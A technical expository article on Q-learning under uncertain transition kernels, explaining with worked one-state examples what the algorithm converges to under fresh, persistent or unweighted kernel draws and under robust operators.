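# Q-learning with uncertain transition models: what it converges to and how far the values can be wrong

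## Q-learning and the ways a transition kernel can be uncertain

Q-learning is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that estimates how much reward each action brings in the long run by acting in an environment and observing what follows. Christopher Watkins introduced it in 1989, and he and Peter Dayan published a fuller proof of its convergence in 1992. The deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari games at a superhuman level, is based on it. Q-learning needs no model of the environment, but its convergence guarantee assumes that one fixed set of probabilities governs what happens next. Engineers and analysts often break this assumption, sometimes on purpose, when they train on a simulator whose physics changes from run to run, pool data from devices in different places, or have several fitted models and cannot tell which is right. The algorithm still produces values in these cases, but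 what they estimate depends on how the probabilities varied while the data was collected.

### Decision processes and their values

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, a transition kernel and a discount factor. The transition kernel P(s′|s,a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a is taken in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps ahead counts as 0.81.

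A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value in a state is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state on. Littman and Szepesvári (1996) recall in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* that in a discounted MDP some policy that maps each state to a single action is optimal, so also using the history to choose actions cannot improve on it. A Q-table has one entry Q(s,a) for each pair of state and action. In the optimal Q-table, that entry is the value of taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, so picking the action with the largest entry in each state is optimal.

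The Bellman optimality operator T turns any Q-table into a new one:

(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

T is a contraction, meaning that if two tables differ by at most d in every entry, then after one application of T they differ by at most γd. Neither taking the maximum over actions nor averaging over next states can widen the gap, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one table satisfies TQ = Q, and repeatedly applying T converges to it from any starting table. This table is the optimal Q-table. With γ = 0.9, 22 applications cut the error to less than a tenth of its initial size. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, also show that no entry of the optimal Q-table can be larger in size than the largest reward divided by 1 − γ.

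A process with a single live state is enough to see all this at work. State 1 pays 1 per step. After each payment the process continues in state 1 with probability p; otherwise it ends, and an ended process has value 0. There is nothing to decide yet, so the table has one entry, V, and the fixed-point equation is

V = 1 + γ[pV + (1 − p)·0], which gives V(p) = 1/(1 − γp).

With γ = 0.9, increasing the continuation probability p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the value from 1/0.55 = 1.818 to 1/0.19 = 5.263, so the value nearly triples although p less than doubles.

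### The update rule

Applying T requires P. Q-learning replaces the sum over next states by the one next state that actually occurred. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in s′, the learner sets

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)]

and leaves every other entry alone. The bracket is the target, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the new target gets against the old estimate.

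Suppose the entry for state 1 is 2 and α is 0.1. If the process continues, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 and the entry rises to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 2.08. If the process ends, the target is 1 and the entry falls to 1.9. The probability of continuing, p, determines how often each update occurs. With p = 0.5, the average movement is half of +0.08 plus half of −0.10, or −0.01, and the entry drifts down towards 1.818. With p = 0.9, the average movement is +0.062, and the entry climbs towards 5.263. The entry stops drifting only where it equals the average target, which is the condition the fixed-point equation expresses.

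### The classical guarantee and the assumption that fails

The convergence theorem says that the Q-table converges to the optimal Q-table with probability 1 if rewards have finite variance and two conditions hold. The learner must visit every state-action pair infinitely often, and the step sizes at each pair must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. A step size of 1/n at the nth visit meets the step-size condition and makes the entry the average of all targets so far. A step size of 1/n² shrinks too fast, so the steps may add up to too little for the entry to reach its optimal value. A constant step size of 0.1 fails because its squares have an infinite sum, and every new target keeps moving the entry by a tenth of the difference between them.

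Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, proved a version of this theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, because published proofs in the field are delicate and several have contained serious errors. Because a computer checked the proof, its assumptions are exact. The behaviour policy, which is the rule that picks actions while the learner collects data, stays fixed. The sequence of state-action pairs is irreducible (every pair can be reached from every other) and aperiodic (returns to a pair do not follow a fixed cycle). The step size at time t is 1/(t + 2)^ν with ν strictly between 2/3 and 1, where the lower limit comes from the method of proof. Here t counts all steps of the run, whereas earlier proofs used a separate visit counter for each pair. Separate counters make the mathematics much easier, but according to Zhang, practitioners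 rarely use them. With a single counter, one must also prove that the step sizes used at each pair sum to infinity.

The one-state process does not strictly satisfy Zhang's hypotheses, because it ends and training has to restart it. Regehr and Ayoub's version covers the restart, because its condition applies only to the next state used in the update and not to where the learner goes afterwards.

An uncertain kernel breaks that same condition. Littman and Szepesvári list it as the requirement that the next state come from the distribution P for the current state and action. Regehr and Ayoub state it more fully. They require that the probability of next state s′, given the entire history up to the current state and action, equal P(s′|s,a), with the same P throughout the run. Their proof builds an auxiliary process from the recorded transitions and uses the condition to show that this process's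 transition probabilities tend to P(s′|s,a). Those probabilities are weighted averages of "the next state was s′" over past visits. If the probability of s′ differs from visit to visit, there is no single P(s′|s,a) for the averages to tend to.

Now let the continuation probability p be either 0.5 or 0.9, with equal weight. Each value gives a candidate kernel. In general, the candidates are P₁, …, Pₙ, with weights w₁, …, wₙ that sum to 1, and the mean kernel is their entry-by-entry average P̄ = Σ wᵢPᵢ. Here the mean kernel has a continuation probability of 0.7. Since P does not appear in the update rule, the program still runs without error. In *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, Kara and Yüksel (2023) separate the question of whether the algorithm converges from the question of what the limit means if it does. Both answers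 depend on when each candidate kernel is in effect.

### Fresh draws, persistent draws and no draws at all

A fresh draw means choosing a candidate at random for each update, independently of the past. For the one-state process, this means tossing a coin before each step to choose between survival probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The chance of surviving the next step is then 0.7, however long the process has lasted.

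Robot simulators contain quantities of this kind. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a policy entirely in simulation to push a puck with a robotic arm, then ran it on a real arm. They varied 95 simulator parameters. One of them, how long each action lasts, represented the physical controller's delays and changed at random at every step.

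A persistent draw is a candidate that stays in force for several steps, for an episode, or permanently. Most of the 95 parameters are persistent draws. Peng and colleagues drew the masses of the arm's links, the damping of its joints and the friction of the puck at the start of each episode, and held them fixed until the episode ended. One training run can therefore contain both fresh and persistent draws, so anyone judging its output has to classify each parameter separately.

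Persistence matters because it makes the past informative. If the coin is tossed once per episode instead of once per step, the chance of continuing at the first step is still 0.7. But surviving that step raises the probability that p = 0.9 from 0.5 to 0.45/0.70 = 0.643, so the chance of surviving the next step is 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5 = 0.757. The probability has changed with the history, even though the state and action are the same. A table with one entry for state 1 cannot record this change. Peng and colleagues gave their policy a memory so that it could infer the dynamics from recent states and actions.

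Current software lets users set how long a draw lasts. mjlab's *Events*, a documentation page for a robot-training simulator, describes three modes: "startup" randomises a parameter once for the whole run, "reset" does so at the start of each episode, and "interval" does so repeatedly, after random waiting times. NVIDIA's *Domain Randomization for RL* has nearly the same three modes, but counts the interval in steps. Its example rescales gravity every 20 steps, so each draw is persistent but brief; with an interval of one step, the draw would be fresh. In "startup" mode, each parallel copy of the simulator keeps its own parameters throughout the run, but a learner that pools data from all the copies still encounters many kernels.

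When a single learner faces one kernel that is chosen once and never changes, the classical assumption holds because all the data come from one P. The only uncertainty is a person's ignorance of which P was chosen.

Persistent draws also occur without anyone designing them. Amiri and Magnússon (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, consider a radio transmitter that chooses among frequency bands while the channel is in excellent, good, fair or poor condition. The transmitter cannot observe this condition, or mode, which switches at random with probabilities that depend on the current mode. A mode may last one step or thousands. If the probabilities of the next mode are the same for every current mode, the draws are fresh, so the model covers both fresh and persistent draws and a continuous range between them. Amiri and Magnússon made up the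 rewards and transition probabilities for their simulation. They also argue that the learner cannot infer the hidden mode, and prove that for any method of guessing it there is some environment in which the method does no better than chance. However, the environment in their proof has the same kernel in every mode, so the mode does not affect the transitions and cannot be inferred from them. When the kernels differ, the history can carry information about the mode, as the rise from 0.7 to 0.757 shows.

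In a fleet of devices, each device is a learner with its own kernel. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity*, give the example of smart home devices in households with different habits, where the same action gets different responses. To protect privacy, the devices share their Q-tables rather than their recorded experience, and a server averages the tables and sends the result back. Wang, Yang and Su (2024), in *On the Convergence Rates of Federated Q-Learning across Heterogeneous Environments*, give the example of connected vehicles in parts of a city with different traffic patterns and local rules. In the one-state process, one learner would always face p = 0.5 and another always p = 0.9. Between averagings, each learner runs ordinary Q-learning in an ordinary MDP. The candidate kernels mix only when the server combines the tables,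 so a description of this setting must include how often the server does so.

Finally, there may be a set of candidate kernels with no probabilities attached. In medicine, decision models for treatment and screening often have several competing data sources, and the choice of source can change which policy the model recommends (Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, 2021, *Multi-model Markov decision processes*). For blood pressure and cholesterol treatment, *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) looks for alternatives whose cumulative loss stays within a prescribed limit under every model in a set. Candidates can also come from stress scenarios in finance or the judgements of different experts (Sester and Decker, 2026, *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty*).

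When the candidate kernels have no probabilities attached, ordinary Q-learning has no data to learn from until someone decides which candidate produces the next transition. Sester and Decker assume a separate simulator for every candidate, so data from one unknown environment would not be enough for their method. They aim at the worst-case value, which is the most a policy can secure when the least favourable candidate applies at each step. An analyst who is willing to put weights on the fitted models faces a different problem, in which one model is drawn once and stays fixed, but the analyst does not know which. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) surveys the possible objectives, including the average return across models, a percentile of the return, and risk measures that depend only on its lower tail.

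All of these arrangements assume that the list of candidates is correct, and it may not be. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, describes work on four-legged robots in which randomising the simulator's dynamics was not enough for transfer to hardware. The engineers first had to improve their model of the motors, and then randomised only what remained uncertain. Sester and Decker state that their guarantees apply to the set the user specifies, whether or not it contains the true kernel.

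### An option to cash out

State 1 has had only one action so far, so its value has not affected any decision. We now add a second action, cashing out. Staying works as before, while cashing out gives a reward of 3 and ends the process, so its Q-value is 3 whatever p is.

The new option can also change the entry for staying, because a learner that stays now can still cash out at the next step. With p = 0.5, staying once and then cashing out is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 2.35, compared with 1.818 for staying for ever. Cashing out at once is better still, at 3. With p = 0.9, it is best to stay for as long as the process lasts, so the entry remains 5.263. A learner that misjudges p loses 2.263 if it cashes out when p is 0.9, and 1.182 if it stays to the end when p is 0.5.

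Q-learning has one entry for staying in state 1, and transitions from both candidates may update it. Without the cash-out option, the entry could converge to its value under either candidate, to the average of those two values, or to its value at the averaged fixed point, which is the optimal Q-table of the MDP whose transitions follow the mean kernel. It could also converge to some other value or keep changing. With the cash-out option, the learned policy depends on whether the entry ends up above or below 3, and the two candidates taken separately give values on opposite sides of 3.

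## A new kernel at every update: convergence to the mean kernel's values

When a new kernel is drawn at every update, ordinary Q-learning converges to the averaged fixed point, the optimal Q-table for the mean kernel P̄. In the one-state process without the cash-out option, the entry for state 1 tends to 1/0.37 = 2.703, the value of a process with p = 0.7. The two candidate kernels give values of 1.818 and 5.263, so the limit matches neither and is well below their average, 3.541.

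### Averaging the operators

Write Tᵢ for the Bellman optimality operator of candidate Pᵢ. Fix a Q-table, and let V(s′) = maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) be its largest entry in state s′. Then

(TᵢQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ Pᵢ(s′|s,a) V(s′).

The maximum acts only on the table. Once the table is fixed, the V(s′) are constants, and the right-hand side is a constant plus a weighted sum of probabilities. In other words, it is affine in Pᵢ, so averaging the results over candidates is the same as averaging the candidates first:

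Σᵢ wᵢ(TᵢQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P̄(s′|s,a) V(s′) = (T̄Q)(s,a).

Here T̄ is the Bellman operator of the mean kernel P̄. Each row of P̄ is non-negative and sums to 1, so P̄ is itself the transition kernel of an ordinary MDP. T̄ is therefore a γ-contraction with exactly one fixed point.

In the example, T₀.₅V = 1 + 0.45V and T₀.₉V = 1 + 0.81V. Their average is 1 + 0.63V, which equals V when V = 1/0.37 ≈ 2.703. An entry at 2 moves on average by −0.01 under p = 0.5 and by +0.062 under p = 0.9. The mean of these two movements, +0.026, is the average movement under p = 0.7. The average movement shrinks to zero as the entry approaches 2.703.

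This identity holds when each operator is applied once to the same table, but it fails when the same candidate's operator is applied twice. Applying T₀.₅ twice gives 1.45 + 0.2025V, and applying T₀.₉ twice gives 1.81 + 0.6561V, so the average is 1.63 + 0.4293V. Applying T̄ twice gives 1.63 + 0.3969V. The coefficients of V differ because the chance of surviving two steps under one candidate is p², which averages 0.53 over the candidates, while 0.7² is 0.49. With fresh draws, the two steps have independent candidates, so the chance of surviving both is 0.7 × 0.7.

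The set of candidate kernels can be infinite. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* gives an example with the same form as the one-state process, but with a continuation probability uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The mean probability is one half, so the averaged operator is 1 + (γ/2)V. With γ = 0.5, its fixed point is 1.333. If the probability is instead drawn once and kept fixed, the expected value is 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.386.

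### Why the data look like those of one MDP

A shorter argument gives the same limit and also proves convergence. At each transition, candidate i is drawn with probability wᵢ, and the next state is then s′ with probability Pᵢ(s′|s,a). The overall probability of s′ is therefore Σ wᵢPᵢ(s′|s,a), which is P̄(s′|s,a). If the draw of the candidate is independent of the past, this holds after every possible history. This is the condition Regehr and Ayoub place on the data, with P̄ in place of P, so their theorem applies unchanged.

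Multiplying these probabilities along a run shows that the record of states, actions and rewards has the same distribution as a record from an ordinary MDP with kernel P̄. The speed of learning and the scatter between runs are therefore the same. A statistical test on the record cannot detect that several candidate kernels were used unless the record includes the draws.

Disagreement among the candidates therefore doesn't affect whether the iterates converge. It is usually measured by the spread δ, the largest L1 distance (sum of absolute differences) between a candidate's row and the mean kernel's row. For continuation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, δ is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If they are 0.4 and 1.0 instead, δ rises to 0.6 and the candidates' own values move apart to 1.563 and 10, but the learner's data keep the same distribution and the limit is still 2.703. It also makes no difference whether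 a candidate that is slippery in one state is slippery in all of them, because each update uses a single row from a new draw.

All this assumes that the learner acts without seeing the draw. *Poisson Tangent Limits and Critical Policy Switching for Sampled Bellman Operators* (2026) studies a related problem where, at every visit, a controller sees a new random set of possible actions before choosing one. That problem is also an MDP with one fixed point, but the expectation is outside the maximum because the controller chooses the best action after seeing each set.

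With the cash-out option, worth 3, the value of state 1 depends on whether the coin is visible. If the coin is hidden, the entry for staying satisfies Q = 1 + 0.63 max(3, Q), which gives 2.89, above the 2.703 it would be worth without that option. Cashing out at once is still best, so state 1 is worth 3. If the coin is visible, the best policy is to stay on 0.9 and cash out on 0.5, which a table without the coin in its state cannot represent. The value of state 1 before the toss then satisfies V = ½·3 + ½(1 + 0.81V), which gives 3.361.

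### Why the table settles

The classical theorem can serve as a black box, but its proof shows which conditions matter. It comes from stochastic approximation, the theory of procedures that take small steps guided by noisy measurements. For the entry that the learner updates at time t, write

Qₜ₊₁ = (1 − αₜ)Qₜ + αₜ(T̄Qₜ + nₜ),

where the noise nₜ is the difference between the sampled target and its average. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, give the calculation for a single kernel P. They write the observed transition as a kernel P̂ₜ with a 1 at the next state that occurred and 0 elsewhere. The noise is then γ(P̂ₜ − P) applied to the current state values. Given the past, P̂ₜ has mean P, so the noise has mean zero. Under fresh draws P̂ₜ has mean P̄, and the rest of the calculation stands with P̄ substituted for P.

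When the example's entry is 2.703, the target is 3.432 if the process continues and 1 if it ends. The noise is +0.730 with probability 0.7 and −1.703 with probability 0.3, so its mean is zero.

Subtracting the fixed point from both sides gives an equation for the error, with one term that the contraction controls and one that averages out. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) combines the two terms for a related problem about reaching a target, and its argument can be adapted to the discounted case. Let η be a positive number small enough that γ + 2η is less than 1, and suppose that from some time on no entry is wrong by more than X. The contraction pulls the error towards γX or less, and the accumulated noise eventually stays below ηX, so the error drops below (γ + 2η)X and stays there. The argument can then be repeated with this smaller bound in place of X. With γ = 0.9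 and η = 0.02, each round lowers the bound by 6%, and 38 rounds lower it tenfold. Later rounds can take far more updates than earlier ones, so the argument establishes convergence but not how long it takes.

The first bound on the Q-values comes from bounded rewards. If all rewards have magnitude at most R and the initial Q-values have magnitude at most R/(1 − γ), then every update target has magnitude at most R + γR/(1 − γ) = R/(1 − γ).

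*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates a theorem by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis that allows the operator to change from step to step, provided all the operators share one fixed point. T₀.₅ and T₀.₉ have different fixed points, so the proof cannot use the drawn candidate's Tᵢ as the operator for that step and count only the randomness of the next state as noise. It has to use T̄ at every step and count the candidate's deviation from the mean as part of the noise. That deviation averages to zero only because the draw is fresh. The theorem allows the variance of the noise to grow with the square of the size of the table's values, and here the variance is 0.170V².

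Kara and Yüksel divide the error differently, measuring the noise at the limiting table, which is fixed. With a step size of 1/n, the accumulated noise is then a plain average of past noise terms, and the rest of the error is at most γ times the current error. Their proof needs no separate argument that the table stays bounded. It assumes only that certain long-run averages exist, so it also covers draws that are not independent.

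### What happens when a condition fails

The result requires the classical conditions on visits, step sizes and rewards. It also requires each draw to be independent of the past given the current state and action, and the weights to be constant or converge.

Independence can fail even when a new coin is tossed at every step, if the behaviour policy depends on the coin and the Q-table does not. This could happen when the policy has access to a simulator's parameters. Suppose the policy always stays when p = 0.9 but stays only half the time when p = 0.5. Two thirds of the recorded decisions to stay then come from p = 0.9, and the process continues after 76.7% of them. The entry for staying tends to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.767) = 3.226. The finished table therefore recommends staying, although a learner that cannot observe the coin gets 2.703 by always staying and 3 by cashing out. The iterates still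 converge, but to the values of the visit-weighted kernel (the long-run frequencies of next states in the learner's own data) rather than those of the mean kernel. Draws that persist across steps also break independence, because past transitions then carry information about the current draw.

Weights can change during a run as long as they settle. An engineer might begin with mostly easy candidates and move gradually to a final mixture. The early mixture biases the targets, but the bias fades and the limit depends on the final weights. Weights can also alternate quickly. If p is 0.5 at odd updates and 0.9 at even ones, small steps average over each pair of updates and the entry still tends to 2.703.

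Slow alternation can prevent convergence. For example, p could stay at 0.5 for a block of updates, then at 0.9 for a block twice as long, and keep alternating, with each block twice as long as the last. With step size 1/n, each block moves the entry by a noticeable amount, however late it comes. The entry eventually swings between about 2.54 and 2.88 forever, although a plot of any one block would look like slow convergence.

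If the learner never tries an action, the entry for that action keeps its initial value, and the other entries converge as if that value were correct. A learner that starts from a table of zeros and never cashes out ends with 2.703 for staying and 0 for cashing out, so its greedy policy is to stay. With enough visits to both actions, the entries would be 2.89 and 3, and the greedy policy would be to cash out.

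Rare visits also slow convergence. *Almost Sure Convergence Rates and Concentration of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a contraction factor of 1 − (1 − γ)d for a learner that updates one state-action pair at a time, where d is the long-run share of steps spent at the least-visited pair. With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.01, the factor is 0.999, so cutting an error tenfold takes about 2,300 applications of the averaged operator, compared with 22 for the full Bellman operator. For a learner that follows its own trajectories, the mean kernel determines the share of steps spent at each pair. The learner can still reach a state that only a candidate with a weight of 1% leads to, but this may take a long time.

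With a constant step size, Q-learning settles into a steady-state distribution instead of converging. *Prelimit Coupling and Steady-State Convergence of Constant-stepsize Nonsmooth Contractive SA* (2024) analyses this distribution and the bias of its mean, and *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation* (2026) covers the case where successive samples are dependent. In the one-state example without cashing out, a step size of 0.1 gives a steady state with mean 2.703 and standard deviation 0.42. The mean has no bias because the example has only one action, so the update involves no real maximum.

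With the option to cash out, the update includes a maximum again. When noise pushes Q, the entry for staying, above 3, max(3, Q) rises with it, but when Q falls below 3 the maximum stays at 3. The fluctuations therefore don't cancel, and the mean of Q settles above 2.89. Two continuations in a row raise Q from 2.89 to 3.04, and a termination after that lowers it to 2.84. The greedy action changes both times, so stopping the run at an arbitrary moment could give either policy.

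The theorem holds under weaker conditions than the bounded rewards assumed in the proof sketch. But if rewards have no finite mean, as with the Cauchy distribution, the average of the targets may never converge.

### Local weights, different rewards and shared draws

The weights may depend on the current state and action. For example, a driving simulator might draw its slippery-road candidate more often on wet roads than on dry ones. Each row of the mean kernel is then Σ wᵢ(s,a)Pᵢ(·|s,a), and the derivation still holds because it doesn't compare rows with one another. This kernel may not be a mixture of the candidates under any single set of weights, so recomputing the limit requires averaging each row with its own weights.

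Candidates can also differ in their rewards. The target is a reward plus a discounted next value, so its average is the mean reward plus the mean discounted next value. The limit therefore uses the mean reward r̄(s,a) = Σ wᵢrᵢ(s,a) together with the mean kernel. Kara and Yüksel's theorem likewise replaces random costs with their long-run mean at each pair.

The limit does not depend on which reward goes with which kernel. For example, if the reward for staying is 1.4 when p = 0.5 and 0.6 when p = 0.9, the values under the two candidates are 2.545 and 3.158. If the rewards are swapped, the values become 1.091 and 7.368. In both cases the mean reward is 1 and the limit is 2.703. If the reward also depends on the next state, the average has to weight each candidate's reward by that candidate's probability of reaching that state, so averaging the reward functions alone would give the wrong number.

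The spread does affect the noise when a batch of transitions shares one draw. This can happen if many parallel copies of a simulator use the same physical parameters at each step and the learner averages their targets into one update. The average kernel over batches is still P̄, so the limit is the same, but the transitions in a batch are no longer independent samples from P̄.

In the example, the share of continuing transitions in a batch of m has variance 0.17/m + 0.04. The first term comes from the ordinary randomness of the next state and shrinks as the batch grows. The second comes from the draw, since p is always 0.2 away from its mean, and a larger batch does not reduce it. If each transition had its own draw, the variance would be 0.21/m. For m = 100, the variance is 0.0417 with a shared draw and 0.0021 with separate draws, so a batch of 100 with a shared draw estimates the mean about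 as precisely as five independent transitions. Even an infinitely large batch would be equivalent to only 5.25. For a fixed total number of transitions, it is better to make more draws and take fewer transitions from each.

### Averages and minima over kernels

Averaging is one of several ways to combine candidates without losing the fixed point. Littman and Szepesvári replaced the Bellman equation's maximum over actions and expectation over next states with general operators, an approach that *Generalized Markov Decision Processes* (Szepesvári and Littman, 1996) covers in more detail. A generalised MDP still has a unique optimal value function if γ is below 1 and both operators are non-expansions, meaning that their output never changes by more than the largest change in their inputs.

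Suppose two lists of numbers, x₁, …, xₙ and y₁, …, yₙ, differ by at most d in every place. Their weighted averages, taken with the same weights, differ by at most d, because the difference between the averages is the average of the differences. Their minima also differ by at most d, because every xᵢ is at most yᵢ + d, so the smallest x is at most the smallest y plus d, and the same holds with the lists exchanged.

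If two Q-tables differ by at most d, the expected next value under each of the n candidates differs by at most d. The average and the minimum over candidates therefore also differ by at most d, and multiplying by γ makes both operators contractions. In the example without cashing out, the fixed point is 2.703 for the average and 1.818 for the minimum.

Littman and Szepesvári also list the maximum, the midpoint, the median and fixed weighted averages of such summaries as non-expansions. They don't list Boltzmann-weighted averages, whose weights depend exponentially on the values, because these can change by more than their inputs do. An engineer who uses Boltzmann weights to give more weight to whichever candidate currently looks worst therefore loses this guarantee.

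*Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (2019) uses the same theory to prove that Q-learning converges with a weighted average of a minimum and a maximum. It cites the rule as covering any linear combination of non-expansions, which is too broad, because twice a non-expansion can double the difference between two inputs. The weights must be nonnegative and sum to 1. An equally weighted average of the mean and the minimum over the two candidates meets this condition, and its fixed point is 1/0.46 = 2.174.

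A contraction has exactly one fixed point, but that fixed point may not be the quantity the analyst wanted. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* proves that a summary over kernels gives a contraction if it never falls when its inputs rise and shifts by c when they all shift by c. Percentiles meet both conditions. However, among such summaries that depend only on the distribution of their inputs, only the expectation, the minimum and the maximum always make the solution of the Bellman equation equal to the same summary of the policy's value under fresh draws.

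In the one-state example, the 25th percentile gives different values when applied at every step and when taken over whole sequences of coin tosses. At each step, the 25th percentile of two equally likely candidates is the lower one, so applying it every time gives 1.818, the value if p = 0.5 always came up. Each sequence of tosses has its own expected return, and the 25th percentile of those returns is above 2. The mean is 2.703 either way, because averaging the expected return over all sequences gives 1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + ….

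The ordinary update rule learns only the average over candidate kernels, and learning the minimum requires a different update. The value of a next state sampled from a random candidate is an unbiased estimate of the mean expected value over candidates, but it does not show which candidate has the lowest expected value. Littman and Szepesvári's convergence result for generalised Q-learning therefore changes how values are combined across actions but keeps the expectation over next states.

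## A kernel that persists over many steps: what the limit becomes

When a candidate kernel stays in force for many steps, the argument for the mean kernel no longer applies, but Q-learning usually still converges. Its limit is the optimal Q-table of a differently weighted average of the candidates. For each state-action pair, a candidate's weight is proportional to how often the learner visited that pair while the candidate was in force. These visits depend partly on the behaviour policy, so two learners with different behaviour policies can end up with different Q-tables in the same environment and recommend different actions.

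Suppose the one-state process draws p once per episode and the learner always stays. Episodes last 2 steps on average when p = 0.5 and 10 steps when p = 0.9. The two values are equally likely, but ten of every twelve visits to state 1 occur in episodes with p = 0.9. The process therefore continues after 83.3% of visits, compared with 70% under the mean kernel. The entry tends to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.833) = 4.0, whereas it tends to 2.703 when p is redrawn at every step.

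### A convergence theorem that does not need the Markov property

The theorem behind this calculation comes from Kara and Yüksel. It applies to any record of states, actions and rewards, whatever mechanism produced it, as long as three conditions hold:

- The learner visits every state-action pair infinitely often, and its step size at the nth visit to a pair is 1/(n + 1).
- At each pair, the average reward over past visits converges to some number r*(s,a).
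- At each pair, the share of past visits followed by s′ converges to some number P*(s′|s,a).

The Q-table then converges with probability 1, from any starting values, to the solution of

Q*(s,a) = r*(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P*(s′|s,a) maxₐ′ Q*(s′,a′).

This is the Bellman equation of an ordinary MDP with reward r* and kernel P*. Kara and Yüksel write it with costs and a minimum, which changes only the signs. Unlike the classical theorem, this theorem restricts only long-run frequencies, so the probability of continuing can rise from 0.7 to 0.757 within an episode without violating its conditions.

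The two averages converge if the process is ergodic, meaning that the long-run frequencies of all combinations of state, action, reward and next state converge, and every state-action pair has a positive share. Draws that restart with each episode meet this condition, as do modes that switch according to a well-behaved Markov chain. The ever-longer alternating blocks of the previous section do not, because the share of continuing transitions keeps oscillating. The process does not need to start in its long-run distribution.

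A special case is a kernel that is drawn once and kept permanently. The transition frequencies in each run then converge to the row of the candidate that was drawn. Without the cash-out option, half the runs end at 1.818 and half at 5.263, so none ends near the average of the two.

### How the proof gets around the hidden candidate

Write V*(s′) for the largest entry of the limiting table in state s′, and Vₜ(s′) for the largest entry of the current one. At a visit to (s,a), the gap between the target and the limiting value Q*(s,a) has two parts:

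target − Q*(s,a) = [r + γV*(s′) − Q*(s,a)] + γ[Vₜ(s′) − V*(s′)].

The first bracket is the noise that would remain if the table were correct. The second bracket comes from the table's current error. Since the update is linear in the target, the total error splits into a part y that receives only the first bracket and a part x that receives only the second.

With step size 1/(n + 1), y is essentially a plain average of all the first brackets so far. By assumption, the average of r tends to r*(s,a) and the average of V*(s′) tends to its mean under P*. Together these limits give Q*(s,a), so y tends to zero.

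The second part, x, shrinks because of discounting, by the same kind of repeated contraction as in the proof for fresh draws. Once no entry of y is larger than some ε > 0, the target for x is at most γ times ε plus the largest entry of x, that is, γ(ε + max x). With γ = 0.9, x therefore keeps shrinking until no entry exceeds 10ε, and the total error ends below 11ε. This holds for every ε > 0, so the error tends to zero.

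This works for persistent draws because the noise is measured at Q* rather than at the current table. The current table and the current candidate are generally correlated. For example, after a string of continuations, the entry for state 1 is high and p = 0.9 is more likely to be in force. A proof that averages the noise at the current table has to deal with that correlation. Measuring it at Q* avoids this, and the bound on the second bracket holds for every next state, whichever candidate produced it.

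The step size 1/(n + 1) is convenient but not essential. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, state a version that allows any step sizes that meet the classical conditions, but they fix the behaviour policy and require that the visible and hidden variables together form an irreducible, aperiodic Markov chain. A POMDP (partially observable MDP) is a decision process in which the learner sees only part of the state. A process with hidden candidates is a POMDP because its full state is the pair (s, i) and the learner sees only s.

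Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan proved in 1994 that Q-learning converges when it treats observations as if they were states. Kara and Yüksel (2021) point out in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* that the 1994 work did not establish whether the limit corresponded to any MDP. Their paper constructs such an MDP for learners that remember a fixed number of recent observations and actions, and the proof of the general theorem is modeled on theirs.

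### Visit shares as weights

Let μ(i|s,a) be the long-run share of visits to (s,a) that take place while candidate i is in force. During those visits the next state follows Pᵢ, so the overall frequency of s′ is

P*(s′|s,a) = Σᵢ μ(i|s,a) Pᵢ(s′|s,a).

This is the visit-weighted kernel. If a kernel is drawn afresh at each step, independently of the action, then μ(i|s,a) equals wᵢ and the result is again the mean kernel. If a kernel is drawn once and kept permanently, that candidate has a weight of 1. Between these extremes, the weights can differ from row to row, even if each candidate is active for the same fraction of the time.

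A small example from Kara and Yüksel has rows that differ in this way. A machine is either working or broken, and a hidden disturbance is either on or off. While the disturbance is on, the machine will be broken at the next step whatever the operator does. While it is off, a working machine keeps working and a repair succeeds. The disturbance stays off with probability 0.9 if it is off, and turns off with probability 0.4 if it is on, so it is off 80% of the time. Under the mean kernel, a working machine keeps working and a repair succeeds with probability 0.8 each.

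The learner's data differ from this in both rows. If the machine works now, the disturbance was absent one step ago, so the machine keeps working 90% of the time. A broken machine is often broken because of the disturbance, which may well still be present. If the operator repairs at random half the time, only 53.3% of repairs succeed in the long run.

A repair costs 1, a step with a broken machine costs 1.5, and the discount factor is 0.7. Solving the Bellman equation for each kernel gives expected costs of 4.15 from the broken state and 0.78 from the working state under P*, compared with 3.67 and 1.17 under the mean kernel. The learner therefore assigns a higher cost to the broken state and a lower cost to the working state than it would under the mean kernel.

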